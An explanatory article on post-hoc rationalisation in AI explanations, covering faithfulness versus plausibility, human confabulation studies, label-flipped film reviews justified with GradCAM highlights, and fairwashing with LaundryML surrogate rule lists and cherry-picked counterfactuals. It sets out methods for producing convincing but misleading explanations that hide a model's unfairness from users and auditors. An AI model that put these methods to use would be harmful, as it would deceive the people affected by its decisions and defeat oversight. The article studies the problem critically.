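# Post-hoc rationalisation: how AI systems produce convincing explanations for altered or wrong decisions

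## What makes an explanation a rationalisation

A post-hoc rationalisation is an explanation built to fit a decision that is already fixed, whether or not it describes how the decision came about. Suppose a bank uses one program to approve or reject loan applications and a second program to write the reasons for each rejection. The second program receives only the application and the word "rejected". One rejected application shows a short employment history and a large existing debt, so the second program writes a paragraph citing both. Every fact in the paragraph may be true, but the second program had no information about how the first one works. It would have written the same paragraph if the real cause had been the applicant's postcode or a clerk who overrode the first program's output by hand.

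Most current AI systems are neural networks, which store what they have learned as millions or billions of numbers that nobody can read as reasons. People still want reasons from them. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of methods for explaining networks that process language, describes accountability as perhaps the core motive, because somebody has to explain the mistake when a model causes harm. It adds that European data protection law already points towards a right to an explanation.

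### The basic terms

The program that rejected the applicant is a classifier. It assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, usually by computing a probability for every class and choosing the most probable. A post-hoc explanation is one produced after the decision, either by a separate method or by the model itself. A common kind, feature attribution, scores each part of the input, such as a word, for its influence on the decision. For the film review "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", an example from the survey, an attribution might score "handsome" as evidence for a positive verdict and "unfulfilling" as evidence against. Most of these methods let the user choose which class to explain. This is how Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, could supply supporting words for a verdict the model had not reached on a film review.

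Language models can also explain their answers in prose. A self-explanation is a model's statement of why it gave an answer, and a chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before the answer. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares the two. Its prompt for self-explanations has the model copy a short answer out of a passage and then add one to three sentences on why the answer follows. Since a language model writes its text in order, the answer is already written when the explanation begins, so the explanation is answer-conditioned, as the loan letter was. A chain of thought is written before the answer, but that alone does not prove that the answer depended on it.

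### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness, which researchers had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process behind the model's decision.

In the loan case, an explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. Suppose the classifier learned from old records in which most loans from one branch ended in default, and that branch's scanner left a small code at the foot of every page. If the classifier rejects the applicant because of that code, a letter that gives debt as the reason is plausible but unfaithful. A letter that gives the code as the reason is faithful, but hardly any applicant would believe it.

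Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate plausibility without faithfulness with a text generator trained on explanations people have written. The generator learns what a good reason sounds like, but nothing in its training ties that reason to the model it is supposed to explain. They worry that a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation beside it, could mistake the explanation for the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for the judge.

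Readers cannot tell from the text alone whether an explanation is faithful, because they would have to understand the model already, and then they would not need the explanation. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg hold that human ratings measure only plausibility. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, although the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided.

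An explanation built into the model may not be faithful either. Many researchers treated attention weights, which determine how much a network draws on each word, as a ready-made explanation, but later studies cast doubt on their faithfulness.

Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, and Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular model, task or group of inputs. The loan letter fails even this looser standard, because its only connection to the classifier's process is the word "rejected".

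### The input, the decision and nothing else

A little notation makes the missing connection exact. Let *x* be the input, *y* the decision and *e* the explanation. A rationaliser draws *e* from P(e | x, y), the probability of each possible explanation given the input and the decision. Let *z* stand for everything else that went into *y*, such as the importance the classifier gave to each field of the form, a hidden rule or the clerk's intervention. The rationaliser never receives *z*, so

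P(e | x, y, z) = P(e | x, y).

Bayes' rule then tells a reader what the explanation is worth as evidence about *z*:

P(z | x, y, e) = P(e | x, y, z) · P(z | x, y) / P(e | x, y) = P(z | x, y).

A reader who already knows the application and the outcome learns nothing more from the letter about how the decision was made, though it may draw their attention to something in the application they had overlooked. If one bank rejects the applicant over debt and another over the postcode, the letter-writing program will produce the same letter for both, apart from any random differences in phrasing.

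Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) built a generator of this form in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*. They trained GPT, an early OpenAI language model, to explain answers to multiple-choice questions. In the version they called "reasoning", the model received the question and the options and wrote an explanation, which a second model used to choose the answer. In the "rationalization" version, the prompt contained the question, the options and the chosen answer, and ended with the word "because".

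The human explanations used as training data were also written after the answer was known. Crowdworkers received each question with its correct answer and explained why that answer was the most appropriate. One question asked what people eating a hamburger with friends are trying to do, and the answer was "have fun". A crowdworker wrote: "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." The explanation is sensible, but the person who wrote it had never seen the model make a decision. Rajani and colleagues acknowledged that explanations written after the label could not count as commonsense reasoning. They still thought such explanations made the model more interpretable, which holds only if interpretability is a weaker requirement than faithfulness.

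The generator may not even have made much use of *y*. As Madsen and colleagues point out, the answer is its only link to the model it explains, and its explanations were nearly identical whether or not it saw the answer. *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers* (2023) proposes a training penalty to fix this, which pushes the generator towards maximum uncertainty about the explanation whenever the label is hidden. The paper calls an explanation "faithful" if it depends strongly on the label. This is a much weaker sense than Jacovi and Goldberg's, because the penalty ties *e* to *y* but not to *z*. A generator could satisfy it perfectly and still defend whichever label it received equally well.

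A model that both makes the decision and writes the explanation might avoid this problem, since *z* is then somewhere inside the explainer. But *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) warns that a large model trained on both tasks could do both well without relying on shared information. Self-explanations could therefore be faithful in a way the loan letter could not, but experiments are needed to show whether they are.

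Rationalisers can also pass a common test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many evaluations assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. A rationaliser with no randomness always passes, because it gives the same explanation whenever the decision is the same. But the assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg report without defending, can be false. Two banks could agree on every applicant in a town, one by looking at debt and the other at postcodes, if the people in debt all happened to live in the same streets.

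### Two uses of the word

Much of the technical literature uses "rationalisation" as a neutral term. *Rationalization for Explainable NLP* (Gurrapu, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) uses it interchangeably with "explanation" and "justification", and defines it as justifying a model's output in natural language. This justification may consist of extracts from the input or new sentences.

In some of this work, the decision does depend on the rationale. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained one component to select pieces of a text and another to make the prediction from those pieces. This leaves open why the first component selected those words, but the prediction was made from them, whereas the loan letter played no such part in the decision.

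Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, use the term in a sense somewhere between the neutral and the critical. They wanted an agent playing the arcade game *Frogger* to explain its moves as a human player would, and they started from the observation that people often make up plausible reasons when pressed. They recorded twelve people thinking aloud as they played, derived a grammar of typical remarks from the recordings, and trained a network to translate game situations into such remarks. The network received the state of the game before the move, the move, and the state afterwards, but nothing about the agent's calculations, so this too is a case of P(e | x, y). The researchers acknowledged that their rationalisations "need not accurately reflect the true decision-making process". People nonetheless found them more satisfying than the two alternatives. One of these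 was a robot that displayed only the utility values of its moves, which were presumably the closest of the three explanations to what drove the agent.

Madsen and colleagues call the technical term a misnomer, because a rationalisation in the dictionary's sense can be false. The critical sense also allows for this, defining a rationalisation as an explanation made to support a given decision without depending on how the decision was reached. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) applies the idea to language models that offer reasons for human choices. Wang worries that a system that predicts choices well and then gives a fluent account of them can look just like one that explains them. Evidence of real explanation therefore has to be something that a program writing reasons for a known outcome could not produce.

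### The human precedent

Psychologists had long before found the same difficulty in people. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a study presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When the interviewer suggested that position had influenced their choice, virtually everyone denied it.

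Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour using general theories about what causes what, not by observing their own thinking. Their best evidence may be that people who had only read a description of an experiment predicted much the same influences that the participants reported. The participants therefore seem to have needed no inside information to give their reports.

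Nisbett and Wilson granted that some shoppers in the stockings study may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, which is what introspection is properly about. This objection may show that people know what deciding was like, but it does not make the shoppers' stated reasons a good guide to why they picked the pair on the right.

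Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, went further and changed the decision itself. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the fifteen, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% by any measure. Independent raters found the reasons for swapped choices as confident, detailed and emotional as the reasons for real ones. In a recent version with AI-written responses instead of faces, Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found that people missed 91% of the swaps.

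Some participants cited features that only the face in their hand had. Others gave a reason that fitted only the face they had originally chosen, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Pure rationalisation could not have produced that reason, so something of the original choice, the *z* of the formula, had survived in their explanations. Human reasons therefore seem to be a mixture of rationalisation and the original basis for the choice.

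Few of these people, if any, were trying to deceive. Deceit is possible, as in Schneider and colleagues' imagined case of a bank employee who turns down a person she dislikes and blames an AI's recommendation, using an invented explanation to support it. But the letter-writing program has no such motive, and its output is still a rationalisation.

A rationalisation can also defend a correct decision. The applicant with the large debt might well have defaulted, and the debt might even have been why the classifier rejected them. Nisbett and Wilson expected people's reports to be accurate whenever the true cause of a response was obvious. By the same reasoning, a rationaliser will tend to be right about systems that decide as people expect, and wrong about a system that rejects applicants because of a scanner mark.

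## One film review explained as positive and as negative

Giving an explainer access to the model, which the loan-letter program lacked, does not solve the problem. In a study whose final version was published in 2022, Schneider and colleagues took their explanations from a method that works directly on a model's internal numbers.

The main material was film reviews from the website IMDb, which a classifier had to sort into positive and negative. One sample review, about 120 words long, discusses a 1939 Warner Bros. crime drama. The reviewer found the film "enjoyable", "really liked" its star, John Garfield, and mentions "nice comical touches". The "one negative comment", near the end, is that Claude Rains was "grossly miscast" as the detective and seemed "out of place". The classifier labelled the review positive. The paper prints the review twice, first labelled "positive" and then "negative",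 each time highlighting the words that support the label. The same model supplied both sets of highlights.

### Four combinations of decision and explanation

Schneider and colleagues imagine a deceiver who can change the model's decision, its explanation, both or neither before they reach the reader. In their medical example, software recommends the best treatment for each patient. A doctor follows the recommendation for patients with private insurance, but gives the others whichever treatment is cheapest and easiest for her.

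For the sample review, the four cases look like this:

| | Explanation true to the model | Explanation untrue to the model |
|---|---|---|
| **True decision** | "Positive", with the words that push the model towards "positive" | "Positive", with some of those words hidden or their scores distorted |
| **Altered decision** | "Negative", with the words that push the model towards "negative" | "Negative", with some of those words hidden or their scores distorted |

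(The paper abbreviates the cases with pairs of letters, but the two mixed pairs change places partway through.)

The deceiver makes an untrue explanation by editing the scores that an ordinary explanation method gives. One way is omission, which sets the score of every word on a chosen list to zero. A company might do this to hide that its model relies on words revealing gender or race. The other way is noise, which multiplies each score by 1 + *r*, where *r* is a random number between −*k* and *k*. A larger *k* allows more distortion. A company might add noise to stop competitors from reconstructing its model.

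Here the decision is altered and the explanation is true, but only in the sense that the highlighted words push the model towards "negative". The explanation is unfaithful because it does not describe what produced the label, which was the deceiver's swap. In the earlier notation, the explainer now has a good part of *z*, namely the model itself, but not the part that determined the outcome. This is also the easiest of the three deceptions, since the deceiver can leave the explanation method unchanged.

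### Why one model can supply both justifications

The classifier was a convolutional neural network, following a design that Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, tested on film reviews, product reviews and other short texts. The network first replaces each word with a list of numbers, its word vector. Small pattern detectors called filters then slide along the text, covering a few words at a time. For the window that starts at word *i*, a filter computes

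c(i) = f(w · x(i) + b),

where x(i) is the vectors of the words in the window joined end to end, w and b are numbers learned in training, and f is a simple non-linear function. The network keeps only the highest value that each filter reaches anywhere in the text, a step known as max pooling. A final layer combines these maxima into a raw score for each class, and a function called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities. Schneider and colleagues trained their version on two thirds of the reviews, and it classified 87% of the remainder correctly.

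The classifier computes the positive and negative scores from the same filters. A filter that responds to "grossly miscast" will probably raise the negative score and lower the positive one, whichever class the classifier predicts. The class it doesn't predict therefore also has a score, and some words in the review raised it.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, devised a way to find such evidence in images. The user of their method, GradCAM, picks a class *c*. The method then works out how much the raw score of *c* would change if the output of each filter rose slightly, and averages this slope over all positions to get the filter's weight:

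α(k, c) = average over i of ∂s(c)/∂A(k, i).

Here s(c) is the raw score of class *c*, and A(k, i) is the output of filter *k* at position *i*. The relevance of a position is the weighted sum of the filter outputs there, with negative results set to zero:

L(i, c) = max(0, Σₖ α(k, c) · A(k, i)).

In an image the positions form a grid, and in a text they form a line. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, worked out a version for text classifiers like Kim's. It starts from v(k), the maximum that filter *k* passed on, and credits every word in the window where that maximum occurred. The score of a word *w* for class *c* is

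E(w, c) = Σₖ max(∂s(c)/∂v(k), 0) · v(k),

summed over the filters whose winning window contains *w*. A filter that counts against *c* drops out of the sum. Replacing "max" with "min" gives the evidence against *c* instead.

All of these formulas include the class *c*, which doesn't have to be the class with the highest score. To justify a false "negative", Schneider and colleagues set *c* to "negative".

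Selvaraju and colleagues regarded this freedom as a strength. They showed a network a picture of a fire hydrant and asked what colour it was. GradCAM highlighted the red lower part for the answer "red" and the yellow cap for "yellow". They also altered a photograph of a dog and a cat imperceptibly, until the network gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99% and "boxer", the dog's breed, about 10⁻²⁰. GradCAM still located the dog when they selected "boxer". They took this as proof that the method is robust to tampering with the image. It also shows that the explanation is only loosely tied to the decision, because a class that the model has all but ruled out can still get a sensible heatmap.

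A method that highlighted the same words for both verdicts could not support two different stories about the film review, but it would explain neither verdict. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) criticises heatmaps that are essentially the same for every class, so that the evidence for a Siberian husky could equally be evidence for a transverse flute. The paper also warns that showing only the explanation for the correct class creates false confidence in the method.

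People can explain a class the model did not choose without intending to deceive anyone. According to *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025), researchers who test these heatmaps have often used the true label as the class to explain, so when the model is wrong, they explain a decision it never made. The paper's own experiments mostly use the predicted label, which can be more revealing. When a network mistook a tiger shark for a hammerhead, the heatmap covered only the tail, whereas it covered the whole body for correctly classified sharks.

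Schneider and colleagues chose GradCAM partly because it had passed basic sanity checks that many other methods failed. *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie* (2019) reports that GradCAM fails another check, because an attacker can modify a network so that its heatmaps change greatly while its predictions hardly change. The deceiver in the IMDb experiment does not need to know how to modify a network in this way.

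### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that only six expressions in the review affect the verdict, and that the model adds up their scores. Positive scores favour a positive verdict.

| Expression | Score in the model | Shown with "positive" | Shown with "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| enjoyable | +1.4 | 1.4 | |
| liked | +1.1 | 1.1 | |
| comical | +0.9 | 0.9 | |
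| miscast | −1.2 | | 1.2 |
| negative | −0.6 | | 0.6 |
| out of place | −0.5 | | 0.5 |

The total is 3.4 − 2.3 = +1.1. The logistic function converts it into a probability:

P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.1)) ≈ 0.75.

So the model's verdict is positive, with 75% confidence. An honest display would highlight "enjoyable", "liked" and "comical". A deceiver who reports "negative" would highlight "miscast", "negative" and "out of place", and all of those scores would be correct. If each display gives its strongest word the darkest shade, "miscast" will look just as decisive as "enjoyable". A reader of the second list cannot see that its 2.3 points were outweighed by 3.4 points from the positive words.

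Even the honest list does not show what the model decided. Suppose a second model has the same scores except for "miscast", which it puts at −2.6. Its total is 3.4 − 3.7 = −0.3, so it gives the review a 43% chance of being positive and its verdict is negative. But its list of positive words is identical to the first model's. Only the signed total distinguishes the two models' decisions, and neither list contains it.

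Schneider and colleagues' definition of an explanation allows negative scores, which mark words that favour a different decision. But they assumed that readers would see only the supporting words, because they wanted explanations to be as simple as possible. They acknowledged that leaving out the opposing words makes deception harder to detect.

Showing both lists would help, though less than the example suggests. A real network does not just add up word scores, and GradCAM's scores need not sum to anything meaningful, so a reader would also need the raw class scores or the probabilities. Knowing what the model decided also doesn't tell people whether it was right. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni showed people the evidence for and against predictions the model was unsure of, along with the predicted class and its probability but not the text itself. They scored people's guesses about the true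 class from −1 (confidently wrong) to 1 (confidently right). With GradCAM's evidence on Amazon product reviews, the average was 0.51 when the model was right and −0.42 when it was wrong, so people had mostly followed the model.

### Two measures of fidelity

Schneider and colleagues propose two measures of how far an explanation departs from the truth. The first, decision fidelity, concerns whether somebody could recover the model's real decision from the explanation:

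decision fidelity = −L(g(x, e), y).

Here *y* is the honest model's decision, *e* is the explanation the reader gets, and *g* is a separate classifier that predicts the decision from the text and the explanation. If the loss L is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, the best possible score is 0 and the worst is −1.

The second measure, explanation fidelity, compares the explanation with the one that a trusted reference method gives for the *reported* decision, *y′*:

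explanation fidelity = 1 − ‖H(x, y′) − e‖ / ‖H(x, y′)‖.

H(x, y′) is the reference method's list of scores. The double bars mean the size of a list, taken here as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A perfect match gives 1.

In the worked example, the false "negative" comes with exactly the scores that the reference method gives for "negative", so its explanation fidelity is 1, the maximum. But a *g* that relied on those three complaints would predict "negative". The model's actual decision was "positive", so decision fidelity is −1, the minimum.

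The opposite can happen when the decision is true. If the deceiver reports "positive" but hides the word "enjoyable", explanation fidelity falls to

1 − 1.4 / √(1.4² + 1.1² + 0.9²) ≈ 0.30.

"Liked" and "comical" still point to the right verdict, so decision fidelity stays at 0, its maximum. An auditor who used only one of the two measures would miss one of these deceptions.

Both measures have weaknesses. Since *g* also receives the review, it could ignore the highlights and work out the verdict from the text. Even the false "negative" would then get a perfect score for decision fidelity. Explanation fidelity depends on the reference method, here GradCAM, which Schneider and colleagues admit may be imperfect. Selvaraju and colleagues compared GradCAM's heatmaps with a more direct test, in which they covered patches of an image and measured how much the class score changed. Over 2,510 images,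 the rank correlation was 0.254, where 1 is full agreement. This was higher than for the existing methods they compared it with, but still low. Perfect explanation fidelity in the IMDb experiment therefore means perfect agreement with GradCAM, which may not describe the network correctly.

### The user study

Schneider and colleagues then tested whether people would accept the altered labels. They recruited 200 people in the United States with at least a high-school education through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant saw 25 film reviews, each with a label and an explanation, and answered the question "Is the classification correct?" on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The label was randomly either the model's real decision or the opposite one, and the explanation always matched the label. The study did not cover omission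 or noise.

The researchers removed participants who spent less than five seconds per question or gave the same answer all 25 times. That left 140 people and 3,500 answers. Mean agreement was 3.74 for true decisions and 3.58 for altered ones. The 0.16-point difference was small but statistically significant (p = 0.008). The researchers concluded that most people might often be fooled, although as a group they could detect the deception.

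The gap looks even smaller beside what a careful reader could have achieved. Suppose the reviews were a fair sample, so that the classifier was right about 87% of them. A reader who recognised every correct and incorrect label, and always answered 5 or 1 accordingly, would have averaged

0.87 × 5 + 0.13 × 1 = 4.48

for the true decisions and

0.13 × 5 + 0.87 × 1 = 1.52

for the altered ones, a gap of 2.96 points. The participants' gap was 0.16.

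In this study, a "true" decision is one the model really made, and roughly one in eight of those would have been wrong about the review. Flipping a wrong decision produces the correct label, so the second calculation includes some correct labels. This mixing shrinks the observed gap, though not by much. If agreement depended only on whether the label fitted the review, the difference between correct and incorrect labels would be 0.16 / (0.87 − 0.13), or about 0.22 points.

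People accepted false labels nearly as readily as true ones, but it is much less clear that the explanations persuaded them. No group saw altered labels without explanations, or with highlights that contradicted the label. The participants may have trusted the label itself, or been inclined to agree with whatever a form proposed. The paper's samples show the full text of the review, so participants could presumably have checked the label by reading. But a review like the one about Garfield takes around half a minute to read and the cut-off was five seconds, so some of the remaining 140 participants could have been skimming. The highlights may even have helped people a little. Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024), in *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, suggest that GradCAM heatmaps may benefit users less than researchers had expected, but the IMDb study cannot settle whether the highlights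 helped.

The p-value also calls for caution, because the t-test seems to treat all the answers as independent. Each person gave 25 answers, and people differ in how readily they agree, so such a test overstates the precision of the result. The participants were mostly men (66%) and aged between 26 and 40 (62%), and they had no stake in the labels. A patient checking a diagnosis would probably read more carefully but also find the evidence harder to judge. The researchers had a second classifier for scientific abstracts but left it out of the user study because the public might not understand the terminology.

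The study also measured whether participants thought the classification was correct, not whether they thought the highlighted words had led the model to its decision.

### Why mixed reviews suit the method

GradCAM can only highlight words that are in the text. The Garfield review contains a real, strongly worded complaint, so the method has something to highlight when somebody selects "negative". Without the remarks about Claude Rains, the negative list might shrink to stray words such as "disaster", which the reviewer uses about a swimming scene. If no filter favoured "negative", the formula would return zero everywhere. The deceiver could still report the false label, but the explanation would look thin or absurd. A thin explanation is therefore a clue, though an unreliable one, that the model did not choose the reported label.

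Schneider and colleagues based their approach on the assumption that the truth is the most intuitive account, since "any deception must contain some reason that can be identified as faulty". A mixed review is a counterexample. An actor in the wrong part is a good reason to dislike a film, and the reviewer did mention it, but the display is misleading because it leaves out other words from the review.

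Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni give the example of a lukewarm Amazon review, titled "OK but not what I wanted", of some oversized kitchen tongs. Their classifier classified it as positive with a probability of 51.4%. GradCAM's evidence for "positive" included "comfortably in my hand", and its evidence for "negative" included "not what I wanted". Either list could be shown with either label. The first phrase comes from a complaint that the handles "didn't fit comfortably", so even a true explanation of the real decision can misrepresent the reviewer.

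Their experiments suggest that this matters to readers. They showed people only the three strongest pieces of evidence for a confident prediction and asked them to guess the class of the text. Answers scored up to 1 for agreeing with the model and down to −1 for disagreeing. On product reviews, which often list good and bad points, GradCAM's evidence scored 0.64 when the model was right and 0.66 when it was wrong. On scientific abstracts, which people had to classify as computer science, mathematics or physics, the scores were 0.65 and 0.41, possibly because a mathematics abstract contains few phrases that sound like physics. However, these were the model's own mistakes, so the wrong class must have had unusually strong support in the text, and someone who flips labels at random to deceive readers will often have weaker evidence to show.

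Film reviews have long been hard to classify from their individual words and phrases. In *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?*, Turney classified reviews by averaging the favourable and unfavourable associations of their phrases, and was right about 84% of car reviews but only 66% of film reviews. *Thumbs up?*, an early study of film reviews, cites the question "How could anyone sit through this movie?", which is plainly hostile although none of its words is obviously negative. Highlighting single words in that question would make a poor case for the negative label, let alone for a positive one.

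The IMDb data may not have especially favoured the deceiver. Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset* describes its reviews as "highly polar". According to the accompanying notes, *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, positive reviews in the labelled data gave the film at least 7 out of 10 and negative ones at most 4, with nothing in between. A strong rating does not rule out a mixed text, as the Garfield review shows, but the most evenly balanced reviews are probably missing. Many participants must then have seen a glowing review labelled "negative" with little in the text to support the label, yet mean agreement with altered labels was 3.58. If persuasive highlights were the cause, agreement should have been higher for mixed reviews than for one-sided ones, but Schneider and colleagues report only a single average for all of them.

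## Searching for, or training, an explanation that suits the decision

The deceiver in the IMDb experiment changed the label and left the explanation method alone. A company can instead keep its decisions and search for an explanation that suits them. One common kind of explanation is a surrogate model, a simple, readable model fitted to imitate an opaque one. The bank from the loan example might publish a page of rules that reproduces its classifier's decisions on most applications. Many different pages of rules would fit those decisions about equally well, and the bank chooses which one to publish. The rules still look like far better evidence than a letter about a single rejection, because they have to fit thousands of decisions at once and applicants can check them against the decisions they received.

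### Why so many surrogates fit

The usual measure of fit is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the surrogate *e* and the opaque model *b* agree:

fidelity(e) = (number of inputs with e(x) = b(x)) / (number of inputs).

Fidelity in this sense is much weaker than faithfulness. The two banks agreed on every applicant, although one went by debt and the other by postcode. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) prove that a surrogate can have perfect fidelity while using only an acceptable feature, even when the opaque model uses only an improper one, such as race. Their proof assumes that the two features always have the same value. Real features seldom match so exactly, but a postcode can carry much of the same information as race.

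They also prove a more general result. Let L be the share of people on which the best surrogate of any kind disagrees with the model. Let ε_R be the share on which the best *opaque* model without the improper features disagrees with it. Then there is a readable surrogate without those features whose disagreement is at most

L + 2ε_R + ε_A,

where ε_A is the extra error, usually small, from keeping the improper features out of an explanation of a model that doesn't use them anyway. If L and ε_R are both 1% and ε_A is zero, a respectable-looking surrogate with at least 97% fidelity must exist.

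The bank can also use a surrogate's mistakes to make the classifier look fairer than it is. Suppose the classifier approves 300 of 1,000 men and 170 of 1,000 women, a gap of 13 percentage points. A surrogate that also approves 130 of the rejected women, and otherwise copies the classifier, shows no gap. It disagrees with the classifier about 130 people out of 2,000, so its fidelity is still 93.5%. A short list of rules probably can't single out exactly those women, but a search through enough lists may find one that comes close.

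Researchers call the models that do nearly as well as the best one a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same killing. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, define it as

{ f : L(f) ≤ (1 + τ) · L(f*) },

where L(f) is the error of surrogate *f*, f* is a reference surrogate such as the best one, and τ is a tolerance. If f* gets 4% of decisions wrong and τ is 0.25, every surrogate with an error of up to 5% belongs to the set. Some of these may treat men and women much more equally than others do.

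### LaundryML

The same research group had already automated the search. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, coined that word for promoting the false impression that a model respects some ethical value. In their main scenario, a group of people complains about a model's decisions, and the company needs one explanation that covers them all. Its "rationalization" problem is to find a readable surrogate that imitates the model's decisions about this group but is fairer than the model. They measured unfairness as the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions:

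unfairness = |P(favourable | group 1) − P(favourable | group 2)|.

Their program, LaundryML, writes its surrogates as rule lists. A reader goes down the list until a rule applies: if the applicant's debt is above 20,000, reject; otherwise, if they have held their job for five years, approve; otherwise, reject. The program records the model's decision about each complainant and then looks for the list with the lowest value of

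(1 − β) × error + β × unfairness + λ × length.

Here the error is the share of the model's decisions that the list predicts incorrectly, and the length is the number of rules. The user sets β, between 0 and 1, and λ. A higher β gives up more accuracy for a fairer appearance.

In an invented example with λ at 0.005, two lists have four rules each. List A gets 5% of the decisions wrong and has an unfairness of 0.13. List B gets 9% wrong and has an unfairness of 0.05. With β at 0.1, A scores 0.078 and B scores 0.106, so the program selects A. With β at 0.5, A scores 0.110 and B scores 0.090, so it selects B, even though the model the lists are supposed to explain is the same.

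The best-scoring list might still mention gender, so LaundryML collects alternatives. It bans one condition in the best list and searches again, repeats this for each of the other conditions, and then does the same with the new lists in order of their scores. The company can pick from the collection by a fixed criterion or by eye.

Aïvodji and colleagues tested LaundryML on two random forests, models that combine the votes of many decision trees. One used US census records from 1994, the Adult Income data, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The other used Florida criminal records published by the news organisation ProPublica to predict whether a person would reoffend within two years. For each dataset, they ran it with twelve settings and collected 50 lists per run. They discarded every list that was more than half as unfair as the forest, then chose the remaining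 list with the highest fidelity.

| | Adult Income (women and men) | ProPublica (Black and white defendants) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfairness of the forest | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Unfairness of the chosen list | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| Fidelity of the chosen list | 0.908 | 0.748 |

On the census data, the rule list hides much of the forest's gap while agreeing with most of its decisions. The list shows a gap of 0.058, compared with the forest's 0.13, and disagrees with the forest on about 9.2% of people. By the same arithmetic as in the bank example, narrowing the gap this much requires different decisions for at most 3.6% of people, so these disagreements are more than enough to explain why the list looks fairer. The researchers also ran FairML, an auditing tool that ranks features by their influence on a model. Being male ranked second in the forest and last in the rule list.

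The ProPublica list is much less convincing, because about one defendant in four could apply its rules to their own record and get the opposite of the forest's decision.

A single complainant is easier to satisfy than a group. LaundryML fits its rule lists to the tenth of the group most similar to the complainant. The researchers tested this on 2,634 women for whom the census model had predicted a low income, which they treated as a rejection, and whose neighbours' decisions had an unfairness above 0.05. With β set to 0.9, the program found each woman a list that agreed with the decision about her and had zero measured unfairness.

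This score is perfect largely because the test was lenient. The chosen list had to match only the decision about the complainant. A list that rejected everybody would pass and would also treat women and men alike, but it might explain little to a woman who received it. At β = 0.9, the search gives the neighbours' decisions little weight, so it does little to avoid such lists.

### Does the disguise hold up on other people?

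Aïvodji and colleagues noticed in preliminary tests that their list for a group had slightly lower fidelity on people outside it. This could help expose a fairwashed explanation, since new complainants might find that it didn't fit them.

Their 2021 study, which covered four datasets, four kinds of opaque model and four definitions of unfairness, largely removed that hope. Surrogates based on logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, could at least halve the original model's unfairness with a fidelity above 92% on the census data and above 81% on the Florida records. The figures were 96% for a Portuguese bank's marketing data and 90% for Taiwanese credit-card data, although the credit-card models had an unfairness of only 0.01 to 0.04, so there was little unfairness to hide. Aïvodji and colleagues found similar combinations of fidelity and unfairness for people whose data had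 not been used to fit the surrogates.

The explanations also fitted models they weren't built for, so a bank could replace its classifier and keep the old explanation. In one test on the census data, a fairwashed surrogate agreed with the neural network it was built for on 95% of decisions, and with three other kinds of model on 93% to 95%, presumably because models trained on the same records make mostly the same decisions.

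The researchers suggest measuring the risk differently, by how unfair the *fairest* surrogate in the Rashomon set is. If even that one is about as unfair as the model, the company has no suitable surrogate to pick. By this measure, the census data left more room for fairwashing than the Florida records did, which agrees with LaundryML's results.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes a platform that applies the same idea to decisions rather than explanations. The platform answers an auditor's test queries with a fair model, chosen to differ from the real model on as few answers as possible.

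### Choosing among true explanations

A counterfactual explanation, which names a change to the input that would have changed the decision, can mislead even when it is true, whereas a surrogate that hides a model's unfairness must be wrong about the model somewhere. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender, Bob, who rejects a woman, Alice, for a loan. He tells her that she would have got it if she had earned up to 10,000 more and worked for two more years. He doesn't tell her that she would also have got it if she had been a man, although that is only one change and he claims to prefer explanations with fewer changes.

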